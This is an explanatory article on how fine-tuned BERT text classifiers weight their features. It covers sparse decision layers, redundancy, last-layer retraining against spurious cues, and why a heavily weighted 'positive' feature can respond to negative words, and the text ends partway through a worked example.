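# How fine-tuned text classifiers use features that respond to negation and opposite-sentiment words

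## How does a fine-tuned classifier turn a sentence into a decision?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a few classes. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a reader's comment "toxic" or "not toxic". A common way to build one is to take a language model that has already learned general patterns of a language from a large body of unlabelled text and train it further on labelled examples of the task. This further training is called fine-tuning. The best-known starting point is BERT, a model from Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018).

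Fine-tuned text classifiers do well on standard tests. The smaller version of BERT correctly labeled 93.5% of the test sentences in a widely used sentiment benchmark. But a high score doesn't show what the model relies on to reach its labels. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) found that one of the most heavily weighted features for "positive" in a BERT sentiment model responds to negative words. This could be a fault in the model, or it could be part of how the model processes phrases such as "not bad". Telling which requires knowing how the model gets from a sentence to a label.

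### From words to a single vector

A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. It also adds a classification token, CLS, at the start and a separator token at the end. "The film is not bad." thus becomes eight tokens: CLS, "the", "film", "is", "not", "bad", the full stop and the separator.

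Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller model, BERT-base. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second text, since some tasks take a pair of texts as input. At this stage, the vector for "bad" doesn't depend on the "not" in front of it, so it would be the same in "The film is so bad."

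BERT-base brings in context through its twelve layers. Each layer begins with twelve attention heads, which move information between positions. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT, describes how they work. For every token, each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The head compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Its output for that token is the weighted average of all the value vectors. If a head gives "not" a weight of 0.7 when computing its output for "bad", most of that output comes from "not".

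A small fully connected network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), follows the attention heads and processes each position separately. It can transform the information already at a position, but it cannot bring in information from another word. So the word "not" can affect the vector at "bad", or the vector at CLS, only through an attention head. Studies that try to trace how a model handles negation rely on this.

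Neither the heads nor the MLP replace the vector that comes in. They add to it, through what engineers call a skip connection. For the vector x at one position, a layer computes

x ← LN(x + heads), and then x ← LN(x + MLP(x)),

where "heads" stands for the combined output of the twelve heads at that position and LN for layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread. Researchers often picture x as a shared workspace into which heads and MLPs write one after another. The picture helps when one wants to trace an effect back to a single head. In BERT it is only approximately right, because every normalisation rescales whatever the earlier components wrote.

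BERT's heads use words to the left and to the right. In OpenAI's GPT, which Devlin and colleagues compare with BERT, each token can use only the tokens before it. The CLS token comes first in the sequence, so under a left-to-right rule it would receive no information from the sentence. In BERT it can receive information from every word at every layer, and its vector after the last layer serves as the summary of the text. Using the CLS vector is partly a convention. Rogers and colleagues note that the vectors at the other positions also contain some information about the whole sentence, and some researchers classify from an average over all tokens instead.

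### From the vector to a probability

Some implementations process the CLS vector once more before they classify. Hugging Face's documentation page *BERT* describes an optional pooling step in the company's software library. This step applies a further linear layer and then the tanh function, which maps any number to the range between −1 and 1 and keeps its sign. AllenNLP, another library, offers a classifier that puts a linear layer on top of this pooled vector. The formula in the original BERT paper uses the final CLS vector directly. Public sources don't show whether the sentiment model that Wong and colleagues inspected includes the pooling step. Hugging Face user barissayil published that model, *bert-sentiment-analysis-sst*, without a model card, which would normally describe such details.

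Tanh keeps every activation between -1 and 1, so a feature can never add more to the score than the size of its weight. Without tanh, a feature with a small weight can still add a lot if its activation is large.

Call the vector that arrives at the end h, with coordinates h₁, h₂ and so on up to h₇₆₈. The last component, the decision layer, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds up the results:

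score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b, or in short, score = Σ wᵢhᵢ + b.

Here hᵢ is the activation of feature i on this text, and wᵢ is its decision weight, which is the same for every text. The product wᵢhᵢ is the feature's contribution to the score, which machine-learning researchers call a logit. The constant b is the score when every activation is zero.

Strictly, BERT computes one such score per class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. With two classes only the difference between the scores matters:

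P(positive) = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₊ − z₋))).

One can therefore subtract the "negative" weights from the "positive" weights and use a single score. If the score is above zero, the probability of "positive" is above one half, and the classifier outputs "positive".

To illustrate the sum with two features instead of 768, let the activations be h = (0.9, −0.4), the weights w = (1.2, −0.8) and the constant b = 0.1.

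| | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Feature 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.32 |
| Constant | | | 0.10 |
| Score | | | 1.50 |

A score of 1.5 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82. Feature 2 pushes the score towards "positive" on this text because its weight and activation are both negative, which makes their product positive. The weight alone therefore doesn't determine which label a feature supports, since the sign of the activation also matters. If feature 2 had an activation of +0.4 on another text and the other contributions stayed the same, its contribution would be −0.32, the score 0.86 and the probability about 0.70.

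Features in real models can take both positive and negative values. Wong and colleagues show a feature in their sentiment model whose activation rises with words such as "likable" and "marvel" and falls with words such as "irritating" and "failure". A description of such a feature needs both groups of words, because either group alone covers only half of what the feature responds to.

The contribution wᵢhᵢ measures a feature's activation relative to zero, which need not be its usual value. If feature 1 had an activation of 0.9 on every text in a dataset, it would add 1.08 every time but wouldn't help separate good reviews from bad ones. Researchers therefore sometimes measure activations relative to their average over a dataset, which can change the sign of a feature's contribution on a given text.

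### What fine-tuning changes

BERT is first pre-trained on text without sentiment labels. Devlin and colleagues select 15% of the tokens in each passage, replace most of those with a mask, and train the model to predict the originals from the surrounding text. They also train it to use the CLS vector to predict whether one sentence follows another in the source document. They warn that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

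Fine-tuning adds only the decision weights to the model, one for each coordinate and class. A two-class task needs 1,536 of them, compared with the roughly 110 million parameters already in BERT-base. Training then adjusts all the parameters, old and new. Devlin and colleagues used three passes over the labelled data, in batches of 32 examples, and reported that fine-tuning takes a few hours or less on a single graphics processor.

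Fine-tuning updates all the parameters at once, so the features and their weights in the decision layer develop together, rather than the layer simply weighting finished detectors for praise and complaint. The process shapes each of the 768 coordinates to lower the training error in combination with the others, and doesn't require any of them to match a concept that a person could name.

It is less clear how deep into the model the changes reach. Nadipalli (2025), in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT-base on film reviews, app reviews and news headlines, then compared each layer's activations before and after fine-tuning using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layers, declined gradually, and dropped markedly after layer 10. It declined more steeply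 for the news headlines than for the two review datasets. These results suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes the last layers.

The measurement probably understates how much fine-tuning changes the activations, because Nadipalli averaged them over all samples before comparing them. If fine-tuning pushes positive reviews in one direction and negative reviews equally far in the opposite direction, the average stays the same even though the model has learned to tell them apart. His closer look at layer 3 suggests this happens. After fine-tuning on film reviews, features there responded strongly to words such as "plot" and "director", and their activations reflected whether the sentiment was positive or negative. It seems safe to say that the late layers change most, but less safe to say that the early ones hardly change.

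### What "feature" can mean

Researchers use the word "feature" for at least three different quantities.

The simplest feature is a single coordinate of a layer, such as h₂ in the example above. Wong and colleagues call this a "deep feature". Coordinates are convenient because the decision layer assigns each of them one weight, so anyone with access to the model can rank them by weight.

A feature can also be a direction, which is a weighted combination of coordinates. For a direction u, the activation is Σ uᵢhᵢ. With u = (0.6, −0.8) and the vector h = (0.9, −0.4), the activation is 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86. A property of the text, such as the presence of a negation, may correspond closely to a direction even if it doesn't correspond closely to any single coordinate.

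The case for treating features as directions rather than single coordinates is algebraic. Rotating the vector h and the weights in the same way in 768-dimensional space leaves every score unchanged, but each coordinate then responds to a different mixture of words. The final sum therefore gives no reason to prefer the original coordinates over other directions. This argument is weaker for models with a tanh step, because tanh acts on each coordinate separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. Even in those models, nothing guarantees that one coordinate represents one idea.

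Third, a feature can be a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that re-expresses a layer's activations using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. The hope is that each unit will be easier to interpret. Nadipalli's autoencoders turn BERT's 768 numbers into 1,024 units. These units belong to a separate model trained on BERT's activations, and the classifier's decision layer has no weights for them. Relating a finding about an SAE unit to a decision weight therefore takes a further step.

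### Negation cues, scope and opposite-sentiment words

A negation cue is a word that negates other words, such as "not", "never", "without" or "hardly". Its scope is the stretch of words whose meaning it affects. In "not bad", the cue is "not" and the scope is "bad". In "hardly a masterpiece", the cue is "hardly", even though it doesn't contain "no" or "not", and the scope is "a masterpiece".

A negation cue affects only the words within its scope. In "It is not long, but it is bad", "bad" lies outside the scope of "not" and keeps its ordinary meaning. A classifier that only registered the presence of both words would treat this sentence the same as "not bad". Negating a word also does not simply turn it into its opposite. "Not bad" is fainter praise than "good", and a film that is not a masterpiece may still be decent. Datasets with only two labels do not capture these differences in degree.

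An opposite-sentiment word is one whose usual sentiment is the opposite of the text's class, such as "bad" or "fails" in a favourable review, or "masterpiece" in a hostile one. These words are often negated by a cue such as "not", but not always. In "The villain is horrible and the actor is superb", "horrible" appears in praise of a performance, and nothing is negated. Negation cues are also different from negative words. "Awful" expresses a negative judgement without negating anything, while "not" negates but carries little sentiment of its own.

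An opposite-sentiment feature has a weight that favours one class, although it activates on words typical of the other. For example, a feature that activates on "awful" would be expected to have a negative weight, such as −0.8, which lowers the positive score. If its weight is instead +1.2, it raises the positive score and is an opposite-sentiment feature.

### Tasks and datasets

Most experiments on this subject use a few public datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences from film reviews, labelled by sentiment. SST-2 is its two-class version and has about 67,000 training examples. IMDB contains whole film reviews, which are much longer and are each labelled positive or negative.

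MNLI is an inference dataset with about 392,000 training pairs. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the classifier predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

Two more datasets cover toxicity, meaning abusive or hostile language. CivilComments contains readers' comments from news sites, rated for toxicity, and some are also labeled with the identity groups they mention. The Wikipedia comments dataset contains comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labeled for toxicity and for narrower types such as threats and insults. Most of the Wikipedia comments are harmless, so a classifier that always outputs "non-toxic" often scores above 90% accuracy, according to Wong and colleagues. They therefore test on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, so that chance accuracy is 50%.

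## How is the decision weight spread, and does a large weight mean that a feature matters?

Sorting the 768 features in BERT's decision layer by weight and studying the top few is a good way to inspect the layer only if those few largely determine the label. Wong and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing the original decision layer, which is "dense" because it uses every feature, with a "sparse" one in which most weights are zero.

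### Fitting a sparse decision layer

To build the sparse layer, they leave the rest of BERT as it is, record its features for the training texts, and fit new decision weights to them. They first standardise each feature:

zᵢ = (hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ is the feature's mean over the data and σᵢ its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. Every standardised feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without this step, a feature that varies only by hundredths would need a large weight to have any effect, and the fitting procedure, which penalises large weights, would work against it.

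The new weights β minimise the prediction error plus a penalty known as the elastic net:

error(β) + λ [ (1 − α) · ½ Σ βᵢ² + α Σ |βᵢ| ].

When the model predicts a number, the error is half the average squared difference between prediction and target. For classification, the error is a logistic loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α divides the penalty between the squares and the absolute values of the weights.

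The absolute-value term makes some weights exactly zero. Cutting a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers |β| by 0.01, as much as cutting it from 1.02 to 1.01, but it lowers ½β² by only 0.00015. The squared term therefore does little to shrink a weight that is already small, while the absolute-value term keeps shrinking it until it reaches zero. The squared term is useful because it spreads weight among correlated features, so they tend to enter the layer together instead of one arbitrarily displacing the rest.

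Wong and colleagues fit the layer at 100 values of λ. They start at the value where every weight is zero and decrease it in equal ratios to a thousandth of that value, using each solution as the starting point for the next. This series of layers, from empty to nearly dense, is called the regularisation path. To choose a layer, they set aside 10% of the training data for validation and take the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy is no more than 5% below the best. They note that other uses may need a different threshold.

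### Keeping only the top five features, or only the rest

They then restricted each layer to the five features with the largest weights, and separately to all the other features. The table shows accuracy in percent for film reviews (SST) and three kinds of Wikipedia comment.

| | Dense: all | Dense: top 5 | Dense: rest | Sparse: all | Sparse: top 5 | Sparse: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |
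| Toxic | 83.33 | 55.35 | 57.87 | 82.47 | 82.33 | 50.00 |
| Obscene | 80.41 | 50.03 | 50.00 | 77.32 | 72.39 | 50.00 |
| Insult | 72.72 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 77.14 | 75.80 | 50.00 |

On SST, the dense layer loses only 0.23 points without its five most heavily weighted features, and with only those five it does little better than chance. The sparse layer, by contrast, relies entirely on five features and scores 1.14 points lower than the full dense layer. Wong and colleagues conclude that the top features of a dense layer can give a misleading picture of the model.

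They found something similar in an experiment with an image classifier. Annotators saw pictures illustrating five features for an unnamed class, along with the features' weights, and guessed which of three images the model would score highest for that class. The annotators were right 63% of the time with features from the sparse layer and 36% of the time with features from the dense one. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

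The comment results are harder to interpret because both parts of the dense layer fail when used alone. On insults, the full layer scores 72.72%, but the top five features and the remaining features each score exactly 50.00%. Removing features may have moved all the decision scores to one side of zero, which is a simpler explanation than the two groups working only in combination.

Suppose the top five features add +2 to the score on average, the other 763 add −2, and the constant b is zero. Each group's sum is 0.5 above its average on an insulting comment and 0.5 below it on a harmless one. The full scores are +1 and −1, so every label is correct. With only the top five, the scores are 2.5 and 1.5, so the classifier labels every comment an insult. With only the other 763, they are −1.5 and −2.5, so it labels every comment harmless. Each group alone therefore scores 50% on a balanced test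 set, although it would separate the comments perfectly with a different threshold.

A classifier that gives every comment the same label scores exactly 50.00% on a balanced set, and random guessing would rarely hit that figure so precisely. If the constant b stayed at its old value in these tests, the dense results for obscene comments and insults may therefore reflect the cut-off more than the features. One remedy is to replace each removed feature with its average instead of zero, which keeps the scores centred. Another is to measure how often a randomly chosen insult scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change that.

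Standardising the sparse layer's features avoids part of this problem, because each feature then averages zero over the data used for fitting. But in the appendix, which covers two toxicity models with six labels each, the sparse layer's top five features also score exactly 50.00% for three of the twelve classifiers. This could happen if the training comments were mostly harmless, because the fitted constant would then be strongly negative and a few features might never lift the score above zero.

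On SST, this objection does not affect the 91.28% for the remaining features, since a badly placed cut-off can only make features look less informative than they are. The dense layer can clearly do without its top five, but it is less certain that those five carry no information about sentiment. The 50.92% in the last column presumably comes from a constant answer, because the sparse layer has little or no weight outside its top five. The dense layer's top five score only 2.18 points higher, and accuracy alone cannot show whether they rank the reviews badly or rank them well but with the cut-off in the wrong place.

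### How many small weights can outvote a few large ones

Even with a correct cut-off, the SST pattern can arise from simple addition. Consider a layer with 105 features and no constant. One hundred of them carry the same signal s, which is +1 on every positive review and −1 on every negative one, and each has a weight of 0.05. The other five carry independent noise, +1 or −1 at random, and each has a weight of 0.2. The score is

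score = 100 × 0.05 × s + 0.2 × (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ + n₅) = 5s + noise.

The five features with the largest weights are noise and give the correct label only half the time on their own, while the remaining hundred are always right. Each noise feature has four times the weight of a signal feature, but together the five have only one sixth of the total weight. Their combined contribution lies between −1 and +1, which is too small to overturn the +5 or −5 from the signal features, so the full layer is always right.

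A real model is unlikely to put so much weight on pure noise, since training would tend to reduce that weight. But the decision layer's weights start at random values, and fine-tuning makes only a few passes over the data, so part of a weight's final size may come from its starting value.

The size of a weight is also an unreliable guide to a feature's importance because very different weights can produce the same scores. If two features always have the same value, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (11, −9) give identical scores on every text, so the data provides no basis for choosing between them. If the features are nearly identical, as in a redundant model, the data constrains the choice only weakly, and the weights depend largely on the starting point or a penalty.

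The sparse layer shows that a handful of features is enough to classify the reviews, but not that the dense layer depended on them, because the sparse layer is a new classifier built on the same features. In the example above, the elastic net would drop the noise features and could keep any of the hundred signal features. Its absolute-value term is the same for one copy with weight 5 as for a hundred copies with weight 0.05, while its squared term is smaller for the hundred copies.

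### How redundant fine-tuned models are

Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, found that BERT-base is highly redundant. They fine-tuned the model in the usual way, then at test time gave the decision layer only two of the 768 coordinates in the final CLS vector. They tried random pairs and picked the ones that scored best on validation data. On separate SST-2 test data, the five best pairs scored between 94.2% and 94.8%, compared with 94.8% for the full vector.

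Two coordinates chosen for their accuracy did what five coordinates chosen for their weight failed to do in the test by Wong and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different fine-tuned models, but it suggests that weight is a poor way to find useful coordinates. Good sets also don't seem to be rare. When Fukuhata and Kano tried only 75 random sets of three coordinates, the best scored 94.3%.

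On MNLI, which has three classes, the best pair of coordinates scored 75.1%, compared with 83.2% for the full vector. The best of 752 sets of three coordinates scored 78.8%. Redundancy is therefore strongest where the decision is simple, as in two-class sentiment.

The sum in the decision layer helps explain why fine-tuning spreads the signal so widely. For a two-class model with logistic loss L, predicted probability p and correct label y (1 for positive, 0 for negative), the effect of a small change in feature i on the loss is

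∂L/∂hᵢ = (p − y) wᵢ.

On a positive review, p − y is negative, so training tends to raise every feature with a positive weight and lower every feature with a negative one. On a negative review, it does the opposite. Training therefore pushes every feature with a non-zero weight towards encoding the class label, so the features adapt to the weights even if the weights began at random.

An experiment by Fukuhata and Kano fits this account. When they froze the pre-trained layers and trained only two new layers on top, accuracy on SST-2 was 78.4%, against 94.8% when they trained the whole model. Most of the learning evidently happens below the decision layer. But the formula also implies that the largest weights have the strongest effect, so the most heavily weighted features should carry a good deal of signal. That makes the 53.10% on SST more surprising. It also makes a misplaced cut-off a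 more plausible part of the explanation.

Redundancy of this kind isn't specific to BERT. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes an experiment on wide neural networks that kept a random subset of the final layer's neurons and set the others to zero, leaving the weights unchanged. Across 500 random draws for each subset size, the test error of large enough subsets fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons kept. The error of an average of independent measurements falls at the same rate, halving when there are four times as many measurements. This supports the view that a wide layer holds many separate estimates of a small number of underlying features.

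Pruning experiments also show spare capacity deeper inside the model. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) reports removing about 40% of BERT-base's attention heads and MLP neurons on six language tasks and then training the model for one more pass. The model recovered better on some tasks than on others. Such results are weaker evidence of spare capacity than a test without retraining, because the extra pass lets the remaining parts take over work that the removed parts did.

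### Four measures of importance

If the raw weight is unreliable for ranking features, the simplest correction is to multiply its size by the feature's standard deviation, giving |wᵢ|σᵢ. A feature with weight 2 and standard deviation 0.01 typically moves the score by 0.02, while one with weight 0.1 and standard deviation 1 typically moves it by 0.1. When a layer is fitted on standardised features, its weights βᵢ = wᵢσᵢ already include this correction. Part of the difference between the dense and sparse rankings in the SST test could come from this change of units.

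A feature can move the score a lot without moving it in the right direction. To measure direction, one can subtract the feature's average contribution wᵢhᵢ over negative texts from its average over positive texts. A single average over all texts is less useful because it can be close to zero even for a feature that separates the classes perfectly.

Ablation measures how much worse the model performs without a feature. One can measure performance by accuracy or logistic loss, and remove features one at a time or in groups. These measures disagree even on the toy layer with 100 signal features and five noise features.

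| Measure | One signal feature | One noise feature |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Weight × standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average contribution, positive minus negative texts | 0.10 | 0 |
| Accuracy lost when removed alone | 0 | 0 |
| Change in logistic loss when removed alone | about +5% | about −2% |
| Accuracy lost when its whole group is removed | 50 points | 0 |

Scaling the weights by each feature's spread doesn't help here, because all the features vary equally. Removing one feature at a time makes each one look unimportant for accuracy, because the other 99 copies still carry the signal. Logistic loss is more sensitive, since it rises when the model's confidence drops slightly, even if the label stays the same. Only removing the whole group shows how much the model depends on the signal, which requires knowing which features belong together.

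The difference between class averages works on this example but can miss features that matter in others. Let one feature be s + n, where n is noise that takes the values +2 and −2, and let a second feature be n alone. With weights 1 and −1, the score is (s + n) − n = s, which is always right. The second feature has the same average on positive and negative texts, so the difference is zero. Without that feature, the score is s + n, its sign depends only on the noise, and accuracy falls to 50%. A feature can matter because it cancels an error in another feature, and only ablation detects this.

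Wong and colleagues suggest another ranking, based on the order in which features enter the regularisation path as the penalty weakens. Features that enter early are the most useful when the layer may use only a few. In their image classifiers, the early features also matched the object category better. But the order describes a series of refitted layers, so it is indirect evidence about the original layer.

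A feature that matters under ablation isn't necessarily easy to understand. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of experiments on attention heads, notes that some heads with readable patterns were dispensable, while others with obscure patterns were critical. Heads are not decision-layer features, but the same caution applies to those features, and one that is easy to describe isn't necessarily important to the model's output.

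### What retraining only the decision layer shows

A different test keeps all the features and changes the weights. If new weights on the same features fix a fault, the features already held the information the classifier needed, and the old weights used it poorly. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) turned this idea into a method called Deep Feature Reweighting.

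The method is for classifiers that rely on a shortcut, a cue that correlates with a label in the training data but doesn't determine it. In MNLI, negation words such as "no" and "never" are more common in contradictions, so a model can use them instead of comparing the two sentences. Researchers divide the data into groups by label and cue, for example "neutral pairs with a negation word". The lowest accuracy on any group, called worst-group accuracy, shows how much the shortcut hurts the model's predictions.

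Deep Feature Reweighting first trains the whole model as usual. It then discards the decision layer, freezes everything else, and trains a new decision layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group, where the cue no longer predicts the label. Kirichenko and colleagues use logistic regression with a penalty on absolute weights, which allows it to drop irrelevant features. They fit it on ten random balanced subsets of held-out data and average the weights.

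In their clearest demonstration, they trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on photographs in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, nearly as good as a network trained on birds without backgrounds. It had learned to recognise the birds, but it gave the background too much weight in its decisions.

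For text, they applied the method to BERT on MNLI and on CivilComments, where the groups depend on the label and on which identity groups a comment mentions. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) later repeated the approach with groups defined by automatically discovered text cues instead of human labels. The two papers' results agree on CivilComments but conflict on MNLI.

| BERT, accuracy in percent | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
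|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, Kirichenko and colleagues | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |
| CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava | 58.97 | 71.84 | 92.59 | 90.99 |
| MNLI, Kirichenko and colleagues | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava | 62.07 | 37.93 | 84.6 | about 81.2 |

On CivilComments, new weights on frozen features raise worst-group accuracy by 13 to 15 points in both studies. For RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT with improved pre-training, Ravuru and Srivastava found a larger gain, from 55.66% to 72.12%. The features evidently contain information about toxicity that the original weights underused for some groups. Average accuracy fell by about 5 points in the earlier study and by under 2 in the later one.

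On MNLI, the worst group in the later study is the neutral pairs with a negation word. It has only 87 examples, so the fall from 62.07% to 37.93% means 21 fewer correct answers on average over three training runs, which is still too large a drop to dismiss. For RoBERTa, the retrained layer did about as well as the original (70.88% against 71.26%).

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the failure to how the cues are distributed across classes. The cues are concentrated in the toxic class in CivilComments but spread over three classes in MNLI, where new weights on frozen features may not be precise enough to correct them. However, Kirichenko and colleagues achieved a gain on MNLI, which counts against this as a full explanation. They balanced the data directly on negation, which the worst-group score also measures. Ravuru and Srivastava pooled groups from nine cues, including word overlap and sentence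 length, so their new layer had to correct for several cues at once.

The source of the retraining data may also matter. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data works much better than reused training data, and the later study drew its groups from the training set. But it also did so for CivilComments, where the method worked, so the conflict remains unresolved.

When Ravuru and Srivastava removed the cues from texts, BERT's predictions changed about 62% less after retraining on MNLI than before. The new weights reduced the model's reliance on the cues, but its worst-group accuracy fell. Reducing the weight on a shortcut helps only if the remaining features can support accurate predictions, and in this model they apparently could not, at least with the weights that the procedure found.

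The weights can also be unstable. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the original recipe, which penalizes absolute weights, three BERT models that differed only in the random seed had MNLI accuracies of 51.51%, 72.11% and 79.72%. In the least accurate model, four coefficients for the discovered cues had the opposite sign to those in the original layer, compared with one in the middle model and none in the most accurate. RoBERTa showed no such reversals, and its accuracy stayed within about 0.3 points. Wong and colleagues use the same kind of penalty to produce their sparse layers, so it would be prudent to refit such a layer with several seeds before interpreting the sign of any one weight.

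Retraining the decision layer can fail even when the model computed the missing information in an earlier layer, because the decision layer can use only what reaches the end of the network. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all the layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

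## Why can a heavily weighted "positive" feature respond to negative words?

Wong and colleagues examined what the dense and sparse decision layers of the SST sentiment model rely on. For each layer, they took the three features with the highest weights for "positive" and drew a word cloud of the words that activate each one. The sparse layer's features activated on words of praise, but the dense layer's second most prominent feature activated on words of criticism.

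The paper gives this as an example of the unexpected features a dense layer can use, and doesn't investigate the cause. There are at least five possible explanations, only some of which would be a fault in the model. The feature's weight may actually be negative. The feature may correct an error in another feature, respond to negative words only when they are negated, or respond to several unrelated things. Or the word cloud may describe the feature wrongly.

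### How LIME describes a single feature

A coordinate of the CLS vector has no label, so Wong and colleagues used LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME normally explains a model's prediction. Here it explains the activation of one feature, in four steps:

1. LIME makes many copies of a sentence and deletes a random selection of words from each.
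2. BERT processes every copy, and LIME records the feature's standardised activation.
3. LIME fits a linear regression that predicts the activation from which words are present. Copies that keep more of the original sentence count for more.
4. The regression gives each word a coefficient, which estimates how much the word raises or lowers the activation in this sentence.

If the activation averages 1.4 over the copies of "The plot is awful" that contain "awful" and 0.2 over those that don't, "awful" gets a coefficient of about 1.2.

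Wong and colleagues ran LIME on the whole validation set and averaged each word's coefficient over the sentences that contain it. They put the 30 words with the highest averages in the word cloud. The study's public code, *Improving Deep Network Debuggability via Sparse Decision Layers* (Wong and Santurkar, 2021), instead puts the top 1% of words in one cloud and the bottom 1%, which lower the activation, in another. The code sets no minimum for how often a word must occur, so a word from a single sentence can enter a cloud.

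A cloud describes only the link from words to activation, so the finding is puzzling only in combination with the feature's decision weight.

### What the word clouds establish

The main figure shows three features per layer, and an appendix figure shows the top five plus some randomly chosen ones. Wong and colleagues describe the dense layer's features and the random ones in the appendix figure as "noticeably more mixed in sentiment" than the sparse layer's. In the text, they point out one feature that responds to negative words, but in the figure's caption they refer to "some".

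Five features are less than 1% of the 768, and all come from one training run of one model. The study does not report how many features have a weight that conflicts with the words they respond to. These would be easy to count by comparing the sign of each weight with whether the feature is more active on positive or negative reviews. It is also unclear how much the odd feature matters, since the dense layer is almost as accurate without its top five features.

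The word clouds probably describe refitted weights rather than those of the original sentiment model. In the paper, "dense" refers to the model's standard decision layer, but in the code by Wong and Santurkar it refers to the last layer on the regularisation path, which has new weights fitted to standardised features under the weakest penalty. The function that prepares the clouds also requires separate weights for "negative" and "positive", whereas the original model has only one set. The accuracy comparison may also use refitted weights. If the clouds do describe refitted weights, the feature's rank isn't due to a random starting weight, because the refit starts from zero, or to its scale, because every feature has a standard deviation of 1. The code also shows that the features come straight from the final CLS vector, without a tanh step.

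Wong and colleagues tested their sentiment clouds by using them to choose word substitutions. In a sentence that the model labeled positive, they looked for a word that supported that label by raising a feature with a positive weight or lowering one with a negative weight. They replaced it with a random word from the same feature's opposite cloud. In one example, changing "likable" to "irritating" lowered the positive score from 0.73 to 0.34. On sentences where a substitution was available with both the sparse and dense layers, the substitutions changed the label 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one.

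These figures pool all the features, so they don't show how the unusual feature behaves, but they fit the impression that the dense layer's clouds are less reliable. If a feature with a positive weight activates on "awful", the procedure would replace "awful" with a word of praise to turn the label negative, which should rarely work. The sparse layer's success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because replacing "likable" with "irritating" would change the output of almost any sentiment classifier, whichever features it used.

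Ablation would be a more direct test. When Wong and colleagues zeroed a single feature in image classifiers, over 30% of the sparse layer's errors disappeared. They report no such test for sentiment classifiers.

### A hidden minus sign

The simplest explanation is that the feature has a large negative weight. In their accuracy test, Wong and colleagues ranked features by the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. If they chose features for the clouds in the same way, a feature with a weight of −1.3 would rank above one with +1.1, and the feature with the negative weight would normally activate on words like "awful".

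Negative words might appear under the heading "Positive Sentiment" because the feature's weight is negative. The captions don't rule this out, because they mention coefficients for the image features but not for the words. The code makes it less likely. When a feature's weight is negative, the function that prepares the word clouds swaps them, so words that lower the activation appear under "Positive Sentiment". This is correct, because lowering the activation of a feature with a negative weight raises the positive score. If Wong and colleagues drew the published figure with this function, a negative weight alone would not explain the negative words under that heading.

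The function could also produce the odd result in another way. It checks whether the weight is greater than zero, so it also swaps the clouds when the weight is exactly zero, as it is for most features in the sparse layer. If the function had used the sparse weights for a feature that only the dense layer uses, it would have shown an ordinary positive feature with its negative words under "Positive Sentiment". A comment in the code reads "ARE THESE SIGNS CORRECT". According to the appendix caption, the signs follow the dense layer, which counts against this mix-up, but the caption's statement may apply only to the randomly chosen features.

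To answer this question, it would be enough to know the feature's signed weight in the dense layer and the difference between its average activation on positive and negative reviews.

### A feature that corrects another feature

A feature can also earn a positive weight by repairing another feature's error. Let y be the verdict of a review, +1 for positive and −1 for negative. Let n be +1 if the review uses grim words to describe the plot and −1 if it doesn't. Half of the reviews in each class use such words, so n carries no information about the verdict. The model has two features:

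h₁ = y − n and h₂ = −0.5y + n.

The first follows the verdict but wrongly drops when the plot is grim. The second rises with grim words about the plot and, more weakly, with a negative verdict, so it behaves like a detector of negative words in general. Yet the model can recover the verdict exactly by giving both a weight of +2:

2h₁ + 2h₂ = 2y − 2n − y + 2n = y.

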